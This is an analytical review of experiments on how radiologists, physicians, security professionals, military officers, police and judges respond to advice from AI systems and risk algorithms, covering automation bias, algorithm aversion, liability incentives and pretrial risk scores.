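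The accuracy of the advice mattered much more than its apparent source. Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. Of the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Participants saw the advice together with the X-ray and never recorded an independent judgment, so some of those who agreed with wrong advice may have made the same mistake without it.

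In a 2023 follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice higher, not lower, when it was labeled as coming from AI. All the advice in that experiment was correct, which may explain the change, given how much seeing errors lowered people's confidence in the model in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

Labeling advice as coming from an AI can also slow people's decisions without changing what they decide. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked members of the public to accept or reject advice about possible fractures on X-rays. In the first experiment, 46 participants accepted AI and human advice about equally often, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. Responses to the AI were also slower in a second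 experiment, which presented the human advisers as expert radiologists. Nobody has shown that doctors hesitate in the same way, but it would be consistent with radiologists rating AI advice lower and still following it.

### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted more errors than Gaube and colleagues had. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers had chosen a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the supposed AI look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

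| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. The radiologists did not read the same images unaided, so the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the help from the right ones with the harm from the wrong ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the study measured responses to supposed AI advice, not to a system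 in use.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 mammography cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at those images slightly less often and more briefly with the AI.

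False alarms had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers could inspect a mark and dismiss it, but they had nothing to check when the AI left no mark. The cases were difficult, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60, so the figures describe its effect on hard images, not on routine screening.

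Less experienced readers may find false AI markings harder to dismiss. In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI markings. False markings reduced the share of scans called unremarkable from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. The share stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group had only three readers, but the pattern matches what Dratsch and colleagues found.

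Withholding an AI's uncertain predictions can limit the harm from inaccurate advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on cases where the AI was inaccurate. Clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI's advice and 62% when uncertain predictions were withheld. The inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 6 points and other practitioners' by 23, though the estimates for these smaller groups are very uncertain. Withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more conditions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

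How many patients an AI harms in practice depends on how often it is wrong and how often doctors follow its mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists judged the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their assisted diagnosis matched a mistaken AI prediction 93 times, in about 2% of AI-assisted observations. In 81 of these, they were also wrong without the AI, so they went from right to wrong in 12. Even doctors who are as easily misled as the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues may seldom make a mistake because of an AI if it is seldom wrong.

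### Language models

Doctors have to question a language model and interpret its answer, whereas image software marks a spot or gives a probability. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with their usual reference sources, either alone or alongside GPT-4. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant, and that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

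That trial can't show whether doctors resisted good advice or failed to obtain it, because they had to decide what to ask. Its result is still often a starting point for claims that doctors resist good advice. *From Tool to Teammate*, which reports a later trial by Everett and colleagues, notes that poor prompting skill was one proposed explanation for the result. Everett and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 to work through a diagnosis with a doctor. *AI Consilium* reports that doctors did better with this system than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. They still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

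*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, another trial of the same 2023 model, randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five cases on treatment and follow-up with or without GPT-4. According to *AI Consilium*, those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and again did not outperform the model alone. *AI Consilium* also cites a review of many studies by Wang and colleagues, which found that language models improved clinicians' diagnoses on average, by amounts that varied widely. The 2024 result is therefore not conclusive, but GPT-4 is now an old system, and none of these trials measures how doctors would respond to advice from a current one.

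Average scores also don't show which advice the doctors accepted. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 71% alone to 83% with a language model. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time.

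Citations made physicians more willing to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. With a supporting citation, adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole change. Still, the physicians seem to have wrongly taken a citation as a sign that the answer was right.

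Other trials have looked for automation bias directly. The 2026 review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomized study in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of it in real consultations, where a chatbot gathered information from patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing these specialists' notes from notes written in consultations without the chatbot. This suggests that the specialists weren't copying the chatbot's assessment, but the notes would be just as similar if they had ignored it.

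### Liability and patients' opinion

In most of these experiments, a wrong answer harmed no patient and exposed no doctor to a lawsuit. In practice, a doctor who disagrees with an AI has to consider what will happen if either of them turns out to be wrong. Suppose that following a wrong AI would cost the doctor an amount $F$ in legal and professional trouble, and overriding a right one would cost $O$. A doctor concerned only with those costs would follow the AI when the probability that it is right exceeds

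$$\frac{F}{F+O}$$

If a doctor is penalized equally for following a wrong AI and for overriding a correct one, the doctor has reason to follow the AI when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If courts or employers penalize following a wrong AI three times as severely, this threshold rises to 75%, and the doctor can have reason to override an AI that is probably right. If they instead penalize overriding a correct warning three times as severely, the threshold falls to 25%, and the doctor can have reason to follow an AI that is probably wrong. Whether greater liability makes doctors more cautious about AI therefore depends on which mistake is easier to blame on them.

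Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, works out a related case mathematically. In this model, a doctor on an online platform can quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis or make an independent one, which takes more effort. The doctor pays a share of the loss from any error and confirms the AI's diagnosis as long as

$$\text{doctor's share} \le \frac{\text{effort saved}}{\text{loss per error} \times \text{accuracy lost}}$$

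Xiao sets the value of the effort saved at 60, the loss from an error at 2,000, and accuracy at 90% for the AI and 95% for the doctor. A doctor who has to bear more than 60% of the loss, which is 60/(2,000 × 0.05), then makes an independent diagnosis. If the loss from an error is 4,000, this limit falls to 30%.

The numbers are assumptions, and the conclusion depends on the AI being less accurate than the doctor. If the AI were more accurate, confirming its diagnosis would both save effort and reduce expected liability, so the reasoning would favour following it whatever the share. Doctors would then have a legal reason to depart from its diagnosis only if courts judged errors made with the AI more harshly than errors made without it.

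There is little direct evidence of how liability affects reliance on AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists lowered their probability estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This counts against an explanation they considered, that liability makes radiologists willing to raise an estimate after seeing the AI's but afraid to lower one in case they rule out a disease that is present. However, the cases came from past patients, so the experiment could detect only habits that radiologists carried over from practice. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. Liability specifically for departing from the AI could have the opposite effect.

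Doctors may also fear being judged more harshly for consulting algorithms, as professionals were in research cited by Dietvorst and colleagues. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* notes that more recent research found that people appreciate professionals who use decision aids. However, in the first study in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated the same medical advice as less reliable and less empathic when they believed it came from an AI. Advice attributed to a human working with an AI was rated no better than advice attributed to an AI alone. The differences were small, and the study did not measure whether doctors change their behaviour in response.

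### Under-reliance and over-reliance in the same task

Clinicians can trust an AI both too little and too much in the same task because they don't know in which cases it is right. In the Barrett's study, endoscopists who had been wrong without the AI accepted its correct indication 36% of the time, and those who had been right accepted its wrong indication 29% of the time. The physicians using a language model were better at telling correct advice from wrong, but they also made both kinds of mistake, accepting correct advice 64% of the time and wrong advice 35%. Encouraging either group to trust the AI more would probably lead them to accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice.

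Doctors have difficulty telling good AI advice from bad because the images the AI misreads are often hard for them to read too. In the Barrett's study, endoscopists working without the AI were wrong 27% of the time on cases the AI got right and 55% of the time on cases it got wrong. Doctors therefore most need to reject the AI's advice in the cases where their own judgment is weakest.

Even a doctor who always gave the AI the same moderate weight would rely on it too little in some cases and too much in others. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study could have gained more from the AI's confident estimates, but they moved too far towards its uncertain ones.

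The form of the advice also matters, because clinicians are more likely to take a second look when software marks something than when it marks nothing. Clinicians are aware that they could miss something the software leaves unmarked. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed 56 staff in two Danish emergency departments that use software to detect fractures. Of these, 54 said they felt more confident when the software marked a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it marked nothing. Radiologists at a large hospital system, by contrast, seemed to trust negative results more. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), they agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results for blood clots in the lung and 84% of its positive ones, although the negative results may have been right more often.

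Finally, a doctor has to know when their own judgment is likely to be wrong. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed the data from the 227 radiologists and found that those who were less accurate on their own gained more from the AI, as one would expect, since they had more mistakes to correct. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more.

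## Experiments with security professionals, officers and civil servants

Many government decisions have no right answer to check them against, whereas researchers can check a radiologist's diagnosis against a biopsy or a panel of specialists. Experiments on security and defence therefore often use simpler tasks, such as forecasting an event a few months away or telling a friendly aircraft from a hostile one. Others ask officers how much they would trust an AI in an imaginary war.

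### Forecasts by national security professionals

Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals who worked on US national security with 301 online workers. A government employee sent the survey to national security email lists, and most of the professionals who answered were government staff or contractors. All but three of the 70 were men, and their average age was 46. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the online workers (3.7 against 2.3 on a scale from 1, "barely ever", to 7, "multiple times a day").

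In each of four tasks, participants made an estimate, saw advice and then estimated again. The first task was to guess a person's weight from the photograph used in the earlier experiments. The other three were forecasts, with advice taken from the Good Judgment Open, a public tournament in which thousands of people predict world events. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, while others read that it came from the tournament's forecasters or, for the photograph, from another person.

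| Question | Advice | What happened | Error of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the person in the photograph weigh? | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | 1 pound |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery cars in 2016? | 20% | No, it delivered 76,230 | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
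| Will the United Kingdom invoke Article 50, the formal start of Brexit, before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

For the forecasts, the last column gives the Brier score, $2(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

The public again gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, less than the typical 0.30 in such studies. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate with human advice, but the public's were more accurate than the professionals' with algorithmic advice.

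The professionals discounted advice from both algorithms and people, and did not give clearly more weight to the same number when it came from people. The experiment is therefore better evidence of resistance to advice in general than of a particular dislike of algorithms. The effect sizes support this reading, since the overall difference between the groups in the weight they gave to advice was 0.60 standard deviations, while the effect of the label on that difference was only 0.23. Logg and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice about a verdict than law students did. They suggest that their result may help explain why pilots and doctors resist algorithms, but on this evidence such experts might resist a colleague's advice just as much.

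The professionals may have had some reason for confidence in their own forecasts, since they knew more about sanctions than the online workers did and some may have had private information. But Logg and colleagues included two questions, about the photograph and Tesla, on which they expected neither group to feel expert, and the low weight the professionals gave to advice is an average over all four questions.

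The finding that the professionals lost accuracy by discounting the advice is less secure, because it depends on only three forecasts. The sanctions came two days before the deadline, so anyone who moved towards the advice of 12% became less accurate. Over the three questions, the advice had an average Brier score of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time. The advice may still have been good, since events with a 12% chance do sometimes happen. With other outcomes, ignoring it could have had quite a different effect on accuracy.

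### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. Horowitz and Kahn cite two wartime accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths.

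After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had to identify ten aircraft in partly hidden images under time pressure. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was correct, so it was right only about half the time.

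When told the adviser was fully trained, people switched their answers most often for the human analyst, but when told it was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured what participants knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much they had used it, and combined the answers into an index. With other characteristics held constant, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% further up and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their understanding of it.

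People who switch may be correcting a mistake, so a high rate of switching isn't in itself automation bias. Few people were near the top of the index, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants who did badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. Among them, the share of switches that corrected an error instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

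Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared errors only in the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's answer against the picture.

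| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted rate of switching to a wrong answer, in wrong-advice rounds only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the rounds counted, whether the AI was right or wrong. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so the chance of following its advice when it was wrong was roughly double the rate in the second row. The last row confirms this with a statistical model of 870 wrong-advice rounds, which adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, trust in AI and background in AI. The cadets' adjusted rate is plausibly between 4.4% and 12.1%, and the public's between 15.0% and 21.3%.

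Doubling the third row in the same way would mean that both groups rejected about 90% of the AI's correct answers, and that the public followed 18% of wrong advice but only 10% of correct advice. More likely, Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when a person switches to it, and someone who already agrees with the AI has no reason to switch. The totals seem to include rounds in which the person already agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 rounds of AI advice in total, close to the 516 counted. Many of the supposed rejections were therefore probably correct answers that the AI had confirmed.

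The figures of 44.4% and 45.1% therefore give little support to the study's conclusions that aversion was more common than automation bias and that West Point had reduced only automation bias. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but it doesn't by itself show calibrated reliance. The AI was right only half the time, and a cadet who ignored all its advice would never have followed wrong advice. A rough calculation suggests that the cadets did better than that. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, they accepted about half of the AI's valid corrections and about a tenth of its wrong ones.

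Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training, which includes work with AI, probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. Other differences could also explain the gap. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The model adjusts for practice accuracy, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets were also 72% male and came from one American academy, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries.

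The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had lived through three more years of rapid change in AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that this delay matters little, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater background in AI reflects the spread of AI tools since 2022. Adjusting for that background accounts only for what the index measures, and its questions may miss what people learn from chatbots that give plausible but false answers. Without a public sample from 2025, it is unclear how much of the difference between 8.3% and 18.2% is due to West Point.

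The cadets switched about equally often for the AI and the human analyst, but nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Favoring a tested adviser is sensible in real life, where testing should reveal which systems work. It didn't help in the experiment because the tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. The cadets had to take the description on trust, as an official would with a supplier's claims.

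### Serving and senior officers

In two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of a real AI system for choosing military targets. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system's recommendations reduced the aversion. These findings come from the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

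Refusing a strike that would kill many bystanders may be the right decision whoever recommends it, so the finding depends on a comparison with human advice. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, both experiments compared the AI with human analysts. Lower stakes may explain why the cadets, by contrast, treated the two sources alike, since a wrong answer about an aircraft on a screen kills nobody. Personnel in an experiment also have more time and less pressure than a wartime targeting cell, and reports have described much quicker approval in wartime.

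For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers in October 2023. They were students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The country's future generals and admirals will come from this group. The students read about a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong adversary, then rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5.

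The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at once and at random, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each separately. Each officer rated nine scenarios that differed in nine respects:

- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, precision and degree of autonomy
- how many civilians died, how many friendly troops it saved and how much it contributed to the mission
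- who regulated it and which other countries used it

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. Average trust was 0.59 for AI with moderate precision, 0.62 with substantial precision and 0.70 with maximum precision. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes. They preferred some human control to full autonomy and trusted AI more under international regulation.

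In *Trust but verify*, an earlier summary of the survey, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members question the merits of teaming with machines. The averages look more favourable than that, since trust was above neutral even at the lowest level of precision. The effects are also modest, as the gap between moderate and maximum precision was 0.11, less than half a point on the original five-point scale.

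The survey can't show whether these officers would follow an AI's advice. They received no advice and made no decision, and the survey included no human adviser for comparison, so the results reveal neither aversion nor appreciation as defined here. Ratings and decisions can differ, as they did for the radiologists who rated supposed AI advice as worse but were equally influenced by it. Lushenko presents his results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology used on the battlefield. An AI adviser that helps a president decide whether to fight at all might raise other concerns.

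### Police officers and selective adherence

Scholars call police officers and caseworkers street-level bureaucrats because they apply government policy to individual people. Public administration researchers, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, worry that these officials may show either automation bias or selective adherence, which is accepting algorithmic advice mainly when it fits their existing views.

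In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, which uses data to recommend where or how police should act. Some recommendations matched the officer's intuitive judgment and others did not, and some came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that confirmed what they already thought. When a recommendation contradicted their judgment, they kept to their own view, according to ALGOPOL's summary of the study, *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023). Explanations did not affect their trust.

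Trusting an adviser more when it agrees with you isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question an officer is right with probability $p$ and the system with probability $a$, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the system is

$$\frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p)+p(1-a)}$$

If an officer and the system are each right 70% of the time, the system is right in 84% of the cases where they agree and 50% of those where they disagree. An officer who trusts the system less after a disagreement is therefore reasoning correctly, and is as likely to be right by keeping the original answer as by switching.

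The same habit sacrifices more accuracy when the system is much better than the officer. If the system is right 95% of the time and the officer still 70%, the system is right in 89% of their disagreements. An officer who follows it only when it agrees remains at 70% accuracy, the same as without the system. Such an officer could often agree with the system and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

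Selective adherence protects people from algorithmic mistakes that conflict with an officer's sound judgment, but not when the officer and the algorithm share a prejudice or when the officer has no view before seeing the advice. This may be why other evidence looks less reassuring. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research on officials who supervise algorithms and reports that police have followed incorrect advice even when their job was to oversee the system and they were not required to follow it.

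Explanations from the system are a common proposal for improving such oversight, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), researchers gave retired police officers and members of the public predictive policing advice with explanations in text, in pictures or in both. The combined form increased the officers' stated trust but did not improve their decisions, and no form helped people trust the system appropriately. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. But greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice people accept is mainly good. Among the physicians who used a language model, citations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

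### How far these groups can stand in for ministers and generals

None of these experiments tested elected politicians, ambassadors or heads of ministries as a group. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can often stand in for elites when there is no reason to expect them to differ, and that today's elites lack the long experience with AI that would set them apart. They also chose a task that fairly junior military personnel perform, and note that nobody in the White House identifies aircraft. That makes an ordinary sample more suitable but the results less informative about the White House.

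The cadets are poor substitutes for today's generals because they are about 23, will start as second lieutenants and have had AI training that most older officers missed. They may be more representative of generals in the 2050s, if their habits last that long. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid-career and late-career officers.

The cadets could compare the aircraft's shape with a guide, but a minister who reads that sanctions will split an enemy coalition has no similar way to check the claim. The minister's situation is more like the harder rounds of the aircraft task, in which the researchers hid one feature completely. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice when the task was harder. The increase is small, but it suggests that officials may rely more on advice they can't check.

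The national security professionals discounted the advice on two questions close to their field, but ministers routinely decide on subjects in which they have no training, so they could discount advice less. In that respect they may be more like the non-radiologists in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice more often than the radiologists did. But ministers often have private information about what a rival leader or their own party will accept, which gives them a sound reason to depart from advice that ignores it.

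Senior officials also have more to lose from a decision that goes wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Lushenko expects that leaders who lost a war after acting on a machine's recommendation could face anything from censure to removal from office. He also suggests that international rules may increase trust partly because they spread the blame. If so, officials' reliance on an AI may depend on who else has approved it as well as on how good it is. No experiment here put participants' careers at risk.

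These experiments also did not test an adviser that people knew to be far better than themselves. The aircraft adviser was no better than chance, and the tournament's forecasts were respectable but missed badly on one question out of three. People might respond differently to a very accurate adviser. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Officials who resist a mediocre system might therefore come to accept an excellent one too readily, including when it is wrong.

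The war college students are the closest match for generals in rank and experience, but they only reported how much trust they had. The national security professionals revised real forecasts, but they are more like the staff who brief a minister than the minister. Their resistance could still affect what the minister does. If analysts give an algorithm's forecast a weight of less than 0.30 in their own assessments, a minister who sees only those assessments will get a diluted version of the forecast.

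## Court records and trials: judges and risk scores

Judges in many American courts see a *risk score* when they decide whether to send a person home or to jail. The score is a statistical estimate of how likely that person is to reoffend or miss court. Court records often show what the person did next, so researchers can study how judges treat an algorithm's advice over thousands of real cases.

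### What the judge sees

More than 40 American counties use the Public Safety Assessment, a score with nine inputs that cover criminal history and age but not race or gender. The assessment rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on six levels each, and gives a yes-or-no rating for violent crime (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation using factors such as how much risk the county will accept, so the recommendation reflects a policy choice as well as a prediction.

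Judges usually have little time to consider a case or its risk score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the process in Kentucky around 2011. A court officer phoned the judge within a day of booking, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge decided within a few minutes. In the large mid-Atlantic city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), judges received a written report with the scores, the recommendation and facts that the algorithm ignored, such as a detailed description of the charges. They generally decided from this report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

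Most of these tools are much simpler than current AI. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one advanced machine-learning tool used to predict crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of the others use older statistical methods, and some just add up points.

Researchers usually measure a risk score's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random person who goes on to offend or miss court above a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The chest X-ray classifier in the study by Agarwal and colleagues had an AUC of 0.85, so judges have had less accurate tools than those radiologists had.

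Even these figures depend on what counts as an offence. Many studies count new arrests, which depend on where police look for crime as well as on who commits it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that arrest data magnify racial disparities, so a score can look accurate partly because it reproduces them. Missed court dates are a cleaner measure because they depend less on policing.

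### Two obstacles to judging the judges

To find out whether an override was a mistake, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it, but nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with the same score, releases 80 and jails 20, and 8 of the 80 offend. If the 20 would have offended at the same rate, jailing them prevented only 2 offences, and the judge looks harsh. But if the judge jailed them because they had threatened witnesses, jailing them may have prevented 10.

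Judges may also have goals other than accurate prediction. A sentence can serve to punish or deter, so a judge may agree with a risk score and still depart from the recommendation based on it. Bail law often lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or commit a new crime. Even then, judges differ in how much risk they will accept to keep people out of jail, so one who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may still agree with its predictions.

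Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems in a study of bail in New York City, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. The law limited the judges to predicting flight or rearrest, which reduced the problem of other aims. Courts assigned cases at random to judges of differing leniency, so the researchers could use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

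They then simulated letting a machine-learning algorithm decide whom to release. The algorithm could have reduced crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

The simulation also showed that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and too harsh with low-risk people whose charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than only the next-riskiest. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that inconsistency caused some of their errors.

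These gains show what a court might achieve by handing the decision to the algorithm, not what judges would do with its advice. In a later analysis of the same data, also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction errors. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such errors gave better results than leaving every decision to judges. Whether it would be better to replace all their decisions depended on how one weighed crime against jailing.

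### A randomized trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of giving a judge a risk score. Imai and colleagues published the first results in 2023, and Ben-Michael and colleagues later reanalysed the data. The judge had to choose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers calculated the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in all 1,891 cases but gave the judge the assessment and recommendation in only about half. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

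| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the formula | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the formula favoured a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Matched when the formula favoured cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

In this trial's own figures, the judge agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time without being shown it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead describe the 70% as how often judges followed the recommendations. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, give or take about 4, which removed roughly a fifth of the disagreements. It did not make the judge harsher overall, since about a quarter of defendants got cash bail whether or not the judge saw it.

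Random assignment also let the researchers compare the judge's error rates without knowing how everyone would have behaved. They counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misbehaved, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved. Let $m$ be the unknown share of defendants who would misbehave on a signature bond. Among all defendants, let $b$ be the share who got such a bond and misbehaved, and $g$ the share who got one and behaved. Then

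$$\text{error rate} = b + (1 - m - g)$$

The term in brackets is the share who got cash bail but would have behaved. Recommendations were randomly assigned to cases, so $m$ should be the same in both groups and cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. That leaves only $b$ and $g$, which are both in court records.

The recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. When the outcome was a missed court date or a violent crime, following the recommendation in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made with or without the score. Most of the extra errors would have been cash bail for people who would not have missed court or committed a violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model in place of the judge, and it did worse than the judge.

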